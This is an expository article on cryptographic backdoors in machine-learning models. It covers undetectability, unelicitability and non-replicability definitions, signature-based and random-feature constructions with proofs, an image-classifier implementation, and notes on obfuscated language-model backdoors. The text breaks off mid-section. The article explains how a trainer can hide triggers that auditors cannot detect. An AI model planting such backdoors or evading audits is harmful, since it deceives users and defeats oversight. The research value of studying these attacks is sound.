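# Formal definitions of undetectable, non-replicable and persistent backdoors in machine-learning models

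## What a planted backdoor is and what undetectable means

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism planted by whoever trained the model. The trainer keeps a secret backdoor key, and anyone who holds it can alter an ordinary input slightly so that the model gives the answer they want. On unaltered inputs, the model behaves as its buyer expects. Security researchers had been planting backdoors in neural networks and building detectors for them for several years before Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined what it would take for a backdoor to escape every detector. They took their definition from cryptography, which already had a precise sense in which two things look the same to anyone with a realistic amount of computing power.

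*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a company called Snoogle. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs approve or deny. The bank tests it on applications it held back from training and finds that it is as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny edit to any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, turns a denial into an approval. The bank's test misses this because it covers only typical applications. Snoogle can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service, in which a customer who wants 20,000 dollars might pay to learn that she should ask for 20,013.57.

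The bank could run more test cases, let an auditor query the classifier at will, or insist on seeing every weight. How much these checks would help depends on what Snoogle can hide, and specifying that requires some definitions.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The honest training algorithm, Train, draws labelled examples from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (here, loan applications with their correct decisions) and outputs a classifier $h$, which maps each input to $+1$ or $-1$. Training usually involves chance, since networks start from random weights, so two runs on the same data give different classifiers. Train therefore defines a distribution over classifiers.

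A backdoor is a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, is also a training procedure with access to $\mathcal{D}$, but it outputs two things: a classifier $\tilde h$ and a backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$. The second, Activate, takes an input $x$ and the key and outputs an altered input $x'$. For every $x$ in some set $S$ of inputs on which the backdoor works, two conditions must hold:

$$\|x-\mathrm{Activate}(x;\mathsf{bk})\|\le\gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde h(\mathrm{Activate}(x;\mathsf{bk}))=-\tilde h(x).$$

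The first condition keeps the alteration within a bound $\gamma$, using whatever measure of distance suits the setting, and the second requires the output to flip. Without the bound, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because Activate could replace the customer's application with an unrelated one that the model approves. A second version of the definition covers models that output a number between $-1$ and $1$. In this version, the key holder also picks a target, $+1$ or $-1$, and the output must be within a tolerance $\beta$ of that target.

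The conditions so far do not require the backdoor to be hard to find. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a crude backdoor that satisfies them. The model checks whether the least significant bits of the input contain a password. If they do, it outputs the answer encoded next to the password; otherwise it behaves like the honest model. Anyone who reads the code finds both the check and the password.

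### Efficient, negligible, indistinguishable

Cryptographers try to hide things only from efficient algorithms, which may use randomness but must finish in time polynomial in a number $n$ called the security parameter. In practice $n$ behaves like the length of a key, in that a larger $n$ makes the secret harder to guess. The inputs have to be longer than $n$ to leave room for it.

A quantity is negligible if, for every polynomial $p$, it drops below $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. So $2^{-n}$ is negligible, while $1/n^{10}$ is not. At small $n$, $2^{-n}$ can be the larger of the two: at $n=10$ it is about one in a thousand, while $1/n^{10}$ is one in ten billion. The two cross near $n=59$, and by $n=100$, $2^{-n}$ is more than ten billion times smaller than $1/n^{10}$.

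A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives a model and guesses whether it came from Train or from Backdoor. Its advantage is the gap between how often it outputs "backdoored" on the two kinds of model:

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr|.$$

If an auditor's test flags 53 out of every 100 models from Backdoor and 50 out of every 100 from Train, its advantage is the difference, 0.03. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, define the same quantity using a guessing game. A fair coin decides which kind of model the distinguisher receives, and the advantage is $|2\Pr[\text{right guess}]-1|$. The auditor guesses right on 53% of the backdoored models and 50% of the honest ones, or 51.5% overall, which gives $2\times0.515-1=0.03$. A test that flags every model catches every backdoor but has advantage zero, because it flags honest models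 just as often.

A cryptographer would count an advantage of 0.03 as a break. If the auditor could order fresh models from the same source and repeat the test, a few thousand repetitions would be enough to distinguish the gap between 50 and 53 from chance. Detecting an advantage of $a$ takes roughly $1/a^2$ repetitions, so an advantage of $1/n^{10}$ would take about $n^{20}$, which is impractical but still polynomial. An advantage is negligible exactly when no polynomial number of repetitions is enough to detect it. When every efficient distinguisher has negligible advantage, the two distributions are computationally indistinguishable.

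Some later papers use a weaker threshold. Choudhary and colleagues require only that the advantage tend to zero as the network gets wider. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) requires the same, but allows the distinguisher unlimited computing power. For example, an advantage of $1/\sqrt n$ tends to zero but is not negligible, and at $n=10{,}000$ it is still 0.01.

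### Three levels of access

A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor outputs are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train outputs. This leaves open how the distinguisher accesses the model, for which Goldwasser and colleagues give three options.

The weakest notion is statistic-access undetectability, where the distinguisher learns only averages over the data, such as the error rate. Formally, for each function $q$ in a family of functions of the model's prediction and the true label, the average of $q$ over $\mathcal{D}$ may differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between the honest and the backdoored model. The bank's original accuracy test is a test of this kind. Under black-box undetectability, the distinguisher can submit any inputs and see the outputs, choosing each input based on earlier answers. Under white-box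 undetectability, it gets the model's complete description, including the architecture and all the weights.

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* links the black-box and white-box cases to two reasons for outsourcing. A company with no machine-learning experts accepts whatever model it receives and tries it out, so it has black-box access. A company that lacks only the hardware can specify the architecture and training procedure and then inspect the weights, so it needs to worry about the white-box case.

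White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability. Suppose an efficient algorithm $A$ can tell the two kinds of model apart by queries alone. Then an algorithm $B$ that has the weights can run $A$ and answer each of its queries by evaluating the network. Evaluation is fast, so $B$ is also efficient, and it has the same advantage as $A$, which contradicts white-box undetectability.

A similar argument covers averages, provided the distinguisher can draw examples from $\mathcal{D}$, as the bank can. For any efficiently computable $q$ with values between 0 and 1, the distinguisher can draw one labelled example, query the model on it, and output "backdoored" with probability $q$. The overall chance of that output is the average of $q$, so a noticeable gap in averages would give a black-box distinguisher a noticeable advantage.

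Neither implication runs backwards. Take the password backdoor and let Backdoor pick a new random password of $n$ bits for each model. An auditor limited to queries has to guess it, with a chance of $2^{-n}$ per guess, and polynomially many guesses still add up to a negligible chance. An auditor with the code simply looks. Goldwasser and colleagues say as much about their own black-box construction, which works for any Train: someone who opens the model may well see that it has a backdoor. Kim told Quanta Magazine that the mechanism could be a bit of Python attached to the network. (With their construction, unlike the password, seeing the mechanism does not let the auditor use it.)

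If Snoogle used the same password in every model, the backdoor would lose black-box undetectability as well. The definition covers every efficient distinguisher, including one with that password written into its code, which could detect the backdoor with one query. This is true even though average accuracy would hardly change, since few real applications contain the password by accident.

### Relative to a baseline, and about distributions

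Under the definition, undetectability is a property of a pair of training procedures, not of a single model.

The choice of Train can make undetectability trivial or impossible. If Train itself planted the backdoor, the two distributions would be identical and the backdoor would be perfectly undetectable. If Train used no randomness and the bank held the same data, the bank could rerun the training and compare the results, so Backdoor would have to output exactly the same weights to avoid detection. What Snoogle can hide therefore depends on which training procedures the bank accepts as honest. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain black-box undetectability for an arbitrary Train, while their white-box results cover particular networks with one hidden layer and random features. Kalavasis and colleagues obtain white-box undetectability for any training method, provided the honest trainer also obfuscates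 the network before release by rewriting it into an equivalent but unreadable form. Their theorem does not apply if the bank refuses unreadable models from everyone.

The problem is more awkward for pre-trained networks because there is no agreed distribution for their honest weights. Choudhary and colleagues construct one by adding a calibrated amount of Gaussian noise to a benign model. They justify this by arguing that each noisy copy classifies every input as the original does, so a sound detector must accept them all. The argument seems right for a detector that only checks whether the model contains a backdoor. It is weaker for a bank that wants to know whether the file came out of the training run it paid for, because a noisy copy did not, even if it has no backdoor.

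Undetectability is a property of a distribution over models, because no single weight file is undetectable by itself. For any particular backdoored file, there is an efficient distinguisher that has a copy of the file in its code and flags only that file. This is compatible with the definition only because Backdoor will almost never output the same file again. Kalavasis and colleagues use a failed construction to show how this constrains the design. The construction would hide a logical formula in each model, satisfiable in the backdoored case and unsatisfiable in the honest one, and rely on the difficulty of deciding satisfiability. With one fixed formula this fails, since a distinguisher can have a satisfying assignment in its code. The backdoor therefore has to draw its secret at random from a distribution whose typical instances are hard, since it is not enough for some instances to be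 hard.

An undetectability theorem limits how well a scanner can perform over many draws from Train and Backdoor. The scanner's hit rate cannot noticeably exceed its false-alarm rate, though it may still be right about a particular downloaded model. The theorem also describes behavior as $n$ grows, while a real network has a fixed size, so a concrete claim about that network needs a separate estimate of how much computation the best known attack would take.

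Undetectability guarantees that the backdoored model is as accurate as the honest one, because any noticeable loss of accuracy is a distinguisher that needs only query access. Suppose Train reached 99% accuracy and Backdoor only 97%. On 1,000 test applications, the honest classifier would make about 10 mistakes and the backdoored one about 30, so counting mistakes would distinguish them most of the time. Backdoored inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in $\mathcal{D}$ whenever the honest model is accurate. Bogdanov and colleagues give an explicit bound for the statistical version. If honest training gives 99% accuracy, backdoored training gives at least 99% minus $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the two distributions. The bank therefore learns nothing about backdoors from its validation score, since Snoogle's classifier had to match the honest one's accuracy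 to count as undetectable.

### Backdoored inputs and adversarial examples

Neural networks have weaknesses that nobody planted. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the model misclassify it, and researchers have found such inputs for many kinds of classifiers. A backdoored input is also an adversarial example if the model classified the original input correctly, which raises the question of what a backdoor adds.

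Goldwasser and colleagues first answer that a backdoor does not depend on any weakness in Train. Even if a training algorithm is so good that its classifiers have no adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for it yields a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example close by, and no efficient test can tell that classifier from the robust ones. Undetectability forces the classifiers to match in accuracy but not in robustness, because accuracy is an average, which can be estimated from a sample, whereas robustness is a claim about every point near $x$, and a search can miss the one adversarial point. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to certifying that a given classifier is robust. Proof that Snoogle ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data would not rule out a backdoor either, because their white-box constructions tamper only with the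 random numbers used in training.

They also compare distances, writing that in $d$ dimensions natural adversarial examples need a change of size about $\sqrt d$, while their backdoors need only $d^{\epsilon}$ for a small $\epsilon$. With a million input dimensions and $\epsilon=0.1$, those sizes are 1,000 and about 4. This is probably the weakest of their distinctions, because the $\sqrt d$ comes from a geometric result about how close random points lie to the boundary of any non-trivial classifier, and a particular trained network may have adversarial examples much nearer than that.

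Anyone can look for natural adversarial examples, while finding backdoored inputs is meant to require the key. This distinction matters most to Snoogle's business, but the 2022 paper's definitions don't guarantee it. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that the paper never analyses how well an attacker without the key could do, and that in its white-box construction for random Fourier features such an attacker can efficiently do better than the key holder. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

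The definitions allow this, as an extreme case shows. Let Backdoor be Train itself, let the "key" be a copy of the weights, and let Activate be any standard search for adversarial examples. If the search reliably succeeds on ordinarily trained models, the result meets the conditions for a backdoor and is perfectly undetectable, yet everyone who has the weights has the key. Undetectability is significant when Train already produces robust models, or when a separate proof shows that the key gives its holder an advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues include the second requirement in their definition. They define backdoor strength as the ratio of the key holder's performance to that of the best efficient attacker without the key, and count a backdoor as meaningful only if this ratio exceeds one.

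Everything so far concerns the model as Snoogle delivers it. After delivery, the bank starts to receive cleaned applications and may train the classifier further. If the backdoor is also non-replicable, seeing those applications does not help anyone without the key make new ones. If it is persistent, it remains after the further training.

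## A backdoor built on digital signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any classifier, whatever training algorithm produced it, without retraining it or seeing its training data. A small circuit beside the classifier checks each input for a secret pattern and overrides the classifier's answer when the pattern is present. In their warm-up version, the pattern is a checksum, which others can learn to copy. The full version replaces the checksum with a digital signature that only the key holder can produce.

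### A checksum that others can copy

The checksum uses only the signs of the $d$ numbers that make up an input. A number counts as 1 if it is zero or positive and as 0 if it is negative. Backdoor splits the $d$ positions into $n$ groups $I_1,\dots,I_n$ and draws a random secret bit $v_i$ for each group. An input passes if every group with secret bit 1 contains an odd number of 1s and every group with secret bit 0 contains an even number:

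$$c(x)=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\bigoplus_{j\in I_i}\operatorname{sgn}(x_j)=v_i\Bigr).$$

Here $\bigoplus$ adds bits modulo 2, and $\bigwedge$ means all $n$ conditions must hold. Backdoor also picks one position, $x_{\text{out}}$, to carry the answer the key holder wants. If the input passes, the network outputs the sign of $x_{\text{out}}$. Otherwise it outputs what the original network would have.

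Suppose a loan application has nine numbers in three groups, with secret bits 1, 0 and 0, and its last number is $x_{\text{out}}$. The honest classifier denies the application, but the key holder wants it approved.

| Group | Secret bit | Signs before | Signs after | Positive numbers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (odd) | + − + | − − + | 1 |
| 2 | 0 (even) | − − + | − − − | 0 |
| 3 | 0 (even) | + + − | − + + | 2 |

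The key holder has to make the last sign positive. That leaves group 3 with three positive numbers, so the key holder flips another sign there. Groups 1 and 2 need one flip each. Three groups need at most four flips, and $n$ groups need at most $n+1$. A flip changes only a number's sign, so 0.02 becomes −0.02, and apart from $x_{\text{out}}$ the key holder can choose the number nearest zero in each group.

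For any given input, the chance that it passes by accident is $2^{-n}$ over the random choice of secret bits. With three groups the chance is one in eight, which is too high to be useful, but Goldwasser and colleagues consider an $n$ of around 2,048. An auditor who can only query the model will then almost certainly never find a passing input, just as she would never guess a long random password.

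The weakness is that anyone with the network's weights can read the secret bits. A customer can also work them out from backdoored inputs. If she knows how the positions are grouped, she needs only one. In the example, the altered application has an odd group followed by two even ones, so the secret bits are 1, 0, 0. If she does not know the groups, she can use the fact that every backdoored input satisfies the same $n$ linear equations modulo 2. With enough varied examples (roughly as many as there are input positions), she can recover the equations by ordinary elimination. She can then make backdoored inputs herself and compete with Snoogle.

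### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from a particular sender. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a public verification key $\mathsf{vk}$. Sign takes the signing key and a message $m$ and outputs a signature $\sigma$, a string of bits that depends on the whole message. Verify takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects the signature.

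Cryptographers define the security of such a scheme with a game. A forger receives $\mathsf{vk}$ and may request signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins if it outputs a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that did not come from these requests. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. "Strongly" means that finding a different valid signature for an already signed message also counts as a win.

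Strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. The existence of one-way functions is about the weakest assumption used in cryptography, and most of the field depends on it.

Signatures improve on the checksum by separating the ability to test an input from the ability to produce one that passes. A circuit that tests a checksum must contain the secret bits, which are enough to produce passing inputs. With signatures, the circuit contains only the verification key $\mathsf{vk}$, which doesn't help anyone sign.

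### The construction

Goldwasser and colleagues treat an input as a string of $d$ bits and divide it into three parts, $x=(w,y,\sigma)$. The last part has room for an $n$-bit signature, $y$ is a single bit for the desired answer, and $w$ is everything else. In the loan example, $y$ and $\sigma$ could occupy the last digits of various amounts, and $w$ would be the rest of the application. Given an honest model $h$ with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the backdoored model is

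$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{vk},(w,y),\sigma)\text{ accepts},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is the signing key. Activate sets $y=0$ to get an application approved or $y=1$ to get it denied, then signs the message $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into the last part. A customer who copies the signature from a friend's approved application gains nothing, because the signature covers the friend's $w$ and Verify rejects it when paired with her own.

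Suppose signatures are 512 bits long. Activate then changes at most 513 bits, 512 for the signature and one for $y$. Each changed bit adds 1 to the squared Euclidean distance, so the distance is at most $\sqrt{513}$, or about 22.6. About half the signature bits will already have the right value, so the typical distance is about 16. Whether this is a small change depends on the size of the input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, or 24,576 bits, so 513 bits are about 2% of it. A short form with a few dozen fields might not have 513 bits available for the signature and $y$.

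For the whole model to be a neural network, the signature check must also run as one. Networks of threshold units can compute any Boolean circuit without extra depth, so the only difficulty is that a typical verification circuit is deep. Goldwasser and colleagues get around this by lengthening the signature to include a transcript of the verification. The network then checks in parallel that each small step of the transcript follows from the ones before, and combines the results with a single "and". The backdoored network is no deeper than the original, as long as the original has at least a fixed number of layers, which is four for certain lattice-based signature schemes. Goldwasser and colleagues say that networks built this way look more like naturally trained ones, but they do not prove that an auditor with the weights would be fooled.

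### Why queries cannot reveal it

The proof of black-box undetectability turns a successful distinguisher into a forger. Suppose that an efficient algorithm $A$, which can only query the model, tells $\tilde h$ from $h$ with noticeable advantage. The two models give the same answer to every query that does not contain a valid signature. Until $A$ submits a validly signed input, its run is the same with either model, and so

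$$\bigl|\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]-\Pr[A^{h}=1]\bigr|\;\le\;\Pr[A \text{ submits a validly signed input}].$$

The forger receives a verification key, runs Train to obtain $h$, and builds $\tilde h$ from the two, which does not require the signing key. It then runs $A$, answers $A$'s queries using $\tilde h$, and applies Verify to each query. The first query that Verify accepts is a forgery, because the forger has not requested any signatures. The probability on the right-hand side is therefore the probability that this forger wins, which is negligible by strong unforgeability.

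### Unelicitability

The forger in this proof could give $A$ all the weights of $\tilde h$, not just answers to queries, because the weights contain the verification key but not the signing key. The proof therefore establishes the stronger result that no efficient search finds an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, even with access to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues state this property without naming it. The usual term, unelicitability, comes from later work that builds similar circuits into transformers.

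A backdoor can be unelicitable and still easy to see. An auditor who opens Snoogle's file may well recognise a signature verifier, which a loan classifier does not need. She can then delete it, and she can also extract the verification key and run Verify on the bank's archive to find every application that Snoogle altered. But she cannot produce a backdoored application herself, and a team that looks for backdoors by searching for inputs that cause misbehaviour will find none, however good its search. To hide the verifier from the auditor, Snoogle would also have to obfuscate the network, as Kalavasis and colleagues do.

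A backdoor can also be undetectable without being unelicitable, as in the extreme case where the "key" is only a copy of the weights. But white-box undetectability implies unelicitability when Train is robust enough that honest models have no inputs of the kind the backdoor creates. A search that found such inputs for backdoored models would fail on honest ones, so an auditor with the weights could use it to tell the two apart, which white-box undetectability rules out.

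Unelicitability concerns only inputs on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree, so it also does not make a model safe against everyone but the key holder. If the honest classifier had adversarial examples, the backdoored one has them too, and an applicant who finds one can get her loan without using the backdoor.

Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had earlier used signatures to protect a classifier, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. In their learning task, genuine inputs contain valid signatures, which the classifier checks. Adversarial examples may exist, but an efficient attacker cannot find them because that would require forging a signature. The same circuit compromises the classifier when Snoogle, rather than honest users, holds the signed inputs.

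### Non-replicability

An auditor who has only the model's weights is in a weaker position than Snoogle's customers, who have examples of backdoored applications. Goldwasser and colleagues define non-replicability by comparing an attacker who has access to such examples with one who doesn't.

The real attacker receives the model $\tilde h$ and can also send inputs to Activate, which returns their backdoored versions. It can do this polynomially many times and can choose each input after seeing the earlier results. The ideal attacker receives only $\tilde h$. Each attacker has to output a pair of inputs $(x^*,\tilde x^*)$, and it wins if they are close together but the model classifies them differently:

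$$\|x^*-\tilde x^*\|\le\gamma\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde h(x^*)\neq\tilde h(\tilde x^*).$$

A backdoor is non-replicable if for every efficient real attacker there is an efficient ideal attacker that does almost as well:

$$\Pr[\text{real attacker wins}]-\Pr[\text{ideal attacker wins}]\le\mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The one restriction on the real attacker is that its $\tilde x^*$ must not be one of the inputs that Activate returned. Without this rule, the attacker could win by sending $x_1$ to Activate, receiving $\tilde x_1$, and pairing $\tilde x_1$ with a slightly altered copy of $\tilde x_1$. The alteration would destroy the backdoor pattern, so the copy would probably get the same label as $x_1$, and the attacker would have a "new" pair without having learned anything.

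A classifier may have adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor, so a requirement that no attacker can find two close inputs with different labels might be impossible to satisfy. The definition therefore requires only that such a pair be no easier to find with access to Activate than without it.

To prove that the signature backdoor is non-replicable, Goldwasser and colleagues build an ideal attacker that simulates the real one. The ideal attacker calls Gen to make its own keys $(\mathsf{vk}',\mathsf{sk}')$, replaces $\mathsf{vk}$ with $\mathsf{vk}'$ in the description of $\tilde h$, and runs the real attacker on the modified model. Whenever the real attacker sends an input to Activate, the ideal attacker signs it with $\mathsf{sk}'$ and returns the result. The real attacker receives a model and responses with the same distribution as in the real experiment, so it succeeds with the same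 probability.

The last step is to transfer the winning pair back to the original model. The input $\tilde x^*$ did not come from Activate, so any valid signature in it under $\mathsf{vk}'$ would be a forgery, and with overwhelming probability it contains none. The argument's conclusion is that the two labels differ because of the underlying classifier $h$ rather than the backdoor. Both models contain the same $h$, so the pair also wins against the original.

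This proof needs strong unforgeability. If the scheme only prevented forgeries on new messages, a customer might be able to change a few bits of the signature on an application she had bought and still have a valid signature. She would then have a new backdoored input for an old message.

### Does the definition capture copying?

The formal definition is a poor test of whether customers can copy a backdoor. The attacker chooses both inputs of the pair, and neither has to resemble anything in the data. Suppose the ideal attacker has one application $a$ that the model approves and another application $b$ that it denies. It changes $a$ into $b$ one bit at a time. The label must change at some step, and the inputs just before and after that step form a winning pair because they differ in a single bit.

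To find where the label changes, the attacker evaluates the model halfway along the path, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. For inputs of 24,576 bits, this takes at most 15 evaluations after the first two. With real-valued inputs, the attacker does the same along a straight line between $a$ and $b$ until the gap between the ends of the remaining segment is smaller than $\gamma$.

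The ideal attacker therefore always wins against any classifier for which it has an input of each label. No real attacker can do better, so the inequality holds for every backdoor in such a classifier, including the checksum and a fixed password. The version for numerical outputs, in which the attacker also names a target value $y^*$, is even easier to satisfy. It requires only that the output at $\tilde x^*$ be close to $y^*$ and doesn't compare that output with the one at $x^*$. If the attacker may name any value, it can evaluate the model at any input and name the result.

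Goldwasser and colleagues suggest considering a robust Train, one whose classifiers have no adversarial examples, because non-replicability would then mean that nobody without the key can find adversarial examples for the backdoored classifier. But robustness on every input would require each pair of neighbouring bit strings to have the same label, and the walk from $a$ to $b$ shows that only a constant classifier meets this requirement.

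The rule against recycling covers only the second input of the pair, which causes a separate problem when the classifier is constant. If the honest classifier denies everyone, the real attacker can send a denied application $x_1$ to Activate, receive an approved one, $\tilde x_1$, and output the pair with $\tilde x_1$ first and $x_1$ second. The inputs are close, their labels differ, and the second did not come from Activate, so the real attacker wins every time. The ideal attacker would have to forge a signature to win. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes the signature backdoor it was written for. The proof fails in this case because it rules out a valid signature only in $\tilde x^*$. Extending the rule to both inputs fixes both the definition and the proof.

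One way to make the definition more demanding is to take the choice of $x^*$ away from the attacker. Draw an application $x$ from the data, give it to both attackers as a challenge, and ask for a close input with a different label. This also fits the business better, since a customer of Snoogle has a particular application that she wants approved. The walk no longer helps unless the decision boundary happens to pass near $x$. Goldwasser and colleagues describe robust training in similar terms. Its objective is to minimise

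$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{B}}\ell(h(X+\Delta),Y)\Bigr],$$

the expected loss $\ell$ after the worst allowed change $\Delta$ to a typical input. A classifier can do well by this measure without being constant, as long as few real applications lie close to the boundary. The signature backdoor would satisfy the modified definition by the same fresh-key argument, with the ideal attacker passing its challenge on to the real one.

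Another option is to let the classifier answer "Don't Know". Goldwasser and colleagues discuss research on such classifiers, though not as a way to repair this definition. Suppose only a pair with one approval and one denial counts as a win. A classifier can then surround its approvals with a "Don't Know" zone wider than $\gamma$, so that a walk from approval to denial crosses the zone without producing a winning pair. In the 512-bit example, the zone would have to be more than 513 bit changes wide, so the classifier might have to answer "Don't Know" to many legitimate applications. The rule against recycling would still have to cover both inputs.

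Neither repair excludes the checksum. Its secret bits are in the weights, so the ideal attacker can read them and backdoor any input. Seeing backdoored examples then gives the real attacker no advantage over the ideal one, so a definition that compares the two is still satisfied. Non-replicability is informative only alongside unelicitability, which ensures that the weights alone are not enough to backdoor an input.

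The published literature comes close to this criticism but does not quite make it. Bogdanov and colleagues, whose objection to the 2022 paper also concerns attackers without the key, do not discuss the choice of inputs in the non-replicability game. Their own definition requires an efficient attacker who has the weights to fail outright, with no comparison to an ideal attacker. The attacker still chooses both inputs, but they must be different inputs with nearly identical outputs, and walking across a decision boundary does not help find them. However, this attacker has no access to Activate, so the definition does not address copying from examples. Kalavasis and colleagues adopt the 2022 definition with the same rule against recycling. Their informal summary omits the comparison to an ideal attacker and says that no efficient algorithm can produce a new pair from old ones. If "pair" means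 any two close inputs with different labels, this is false for ordinary classifiers, because the walk produces such a pair.

These problems concern the definition more than the backdoor. Strong unforgeability directly guarantees that a customer who has bought any number of signed applications cannot produce another one. This protects Snoogle's business from copying, but not from competitors who find natural adversarial examples. The guarantee requires a place to put the signature. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicability for language models as an open problem, partly because a text prompt has no obvious "least significant" part to hold a signature of the rest.

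### An implementation for images

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They ran a signature verifier alongside ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and hid a message and its signature in the pixel values. When the verifier accepts the signature, it replaces the network's prediction with a wrong one.

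The backdoor was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten categories, with a common signature scheme called Ed25519, whose signatures are 512 bits long. An unmodified network classified 92.26% of the ordinary test images correctly and 92.29% of the signed ones, so the hidden bits by themselves did not reduce its accuracy. The backdoored model's accuracy on signed images was 0.80%, but it was 92.29% when the signature was in the wrong place in the image. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%.

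These numbers show that the mechanism works without hurting ordinary performance. The experiments include no attacker who tries to forge or copy the backdoor, so they are not evidence that doing so is hard. To support that claim, Ngo and colleagues rely on the security of the signature scheme and restate the 2022 proof of non-replicability, again barring the real attacker from reusing only the second input.

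The circuit also has defensive uses, such as proving who owns a model. The owner prepares 100 images with deliberately wrong labels and gives an auditor valid signatures for them. The model reproduced every wrong label with the signatures, but without them it matched 14% on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the classifier does not remove this watermark, because the verifier is separate from the weights being trained. But a thief could train a new network to imitate the model's answers, and the copy would not contain the verifier.

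One of the two limitations Ngo and colleagues name is the time it takes to extract the message and signature from an image. With Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, a signature takes up 2,420 bytes, too much for a CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, decoding it took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary classification by ResNet-18. The ratio was lower for larger networks, and they expect faster decoding methods to reduce it further. The delay could also reveal the backdoor, because the model has to decode every image to check for a signature, and a customer who timed her queries might notice. Black-box undetectability does not cover this, because the distinguisher in its definition receives only the model's outputs, not their timing.

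The other limitation is that the scheme requires strict black-box access. The verifier is a separate block of code, so anyone who obtains the complete model can find and remove it.

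## A backdoor hidden in the random features of a one-layer network

An auditor who opens the model file and recognises the signature verifier can detect the signature backdoor. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, the backdoored network has the same architecture as the honest one and computes its answers in the same way. It differs only in the distribution used to generate the random numbers in its first layer. An auditor who could tell the two distributions apart could also solve problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

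### Learning with random features

The construction targets random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, and Train never adjusts that layer's weights. For each of $m$ hidden units, it draws a vector $g_i$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers and a phase $b_i$ between 0 and 1. The unit then computes the feature

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr),$$

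where the inner product $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The cosine repeats whenever $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i$ grows by 1, so only the fractional part matters. Train then fits output weights $w_i$ with any method for learning a linear classifier, and the final answer is the sign of $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$.

With enough random features, this simple classifier approximates a kernel method, which classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples and takes much more computation to run. Using random features also helps Snoogle, because the bank expects the first layer to look random.

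### Flipping every feature

Backdoor draws a secret vector $\mathsf{bk}$. It then draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks Gaussian, except that $\langle g_i,\mathsf{bk}\rangle$ always lies very close to a half-integer, such as 7.5 or −2.5. Activate adds $\mathsf{bk}$ to the input, so $x'=x+\mathsf{bk}$.

Take a unit with $\langle g,x\rangle=3$, phase 0.1 and $\langle g,\mathsf{bk}\rangle=7.5$. Before the change, the feature is $\cos(2\pi\cdot3.1)=0.809$. Adding the key turns 3.1 into 10.6, and $\cos(2\pi\cdot10.6)=-0.809$. The seven whole turns change nothing, and the remaining half turn reverses the sign. The same happens in every other unit, whatever its phase:

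| Unit | Output weight | $\langle g,x\rangle+b$ | Feature before | $\langle g,\mathsf{bk}\rangle$ | Feature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2/3 | 3.10 | 0.809 | 7.5 | −0.809 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1.30 | −0.309 | −2.5 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.45 | −0.951 | 11.5 | 0.951 |

The weighted sum changes from −1.06 to 1.06, which turns the denial into an approval. Adding the key again would bring the denial back. The signature backdoor lets the key holder choose the model's answer, but this one only reverses it, so a customer whose application would have been approved anyway would be denied after adding the key.

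If an inner product is only near a half-integer, the feature becomes only approximately its negative. With 7.48 in place of 7.5, the first feature becomes −0.876. In general, if each inner product is within $\tau$ of a half-integer, each feature lands within $2\pi\tau$ of its negative. The output weights have Euclidean length 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the weighted sum lands within $2\pi\tau\sqrt m$ of its negative.

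### The theorem and its margin assumption

The answer is certain to flip only if the original sum is larger in absolute value than this error. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume a margin, meaning that for some constant $a$, the sum has absolute value at least $m^{-a}$ on every valid input.

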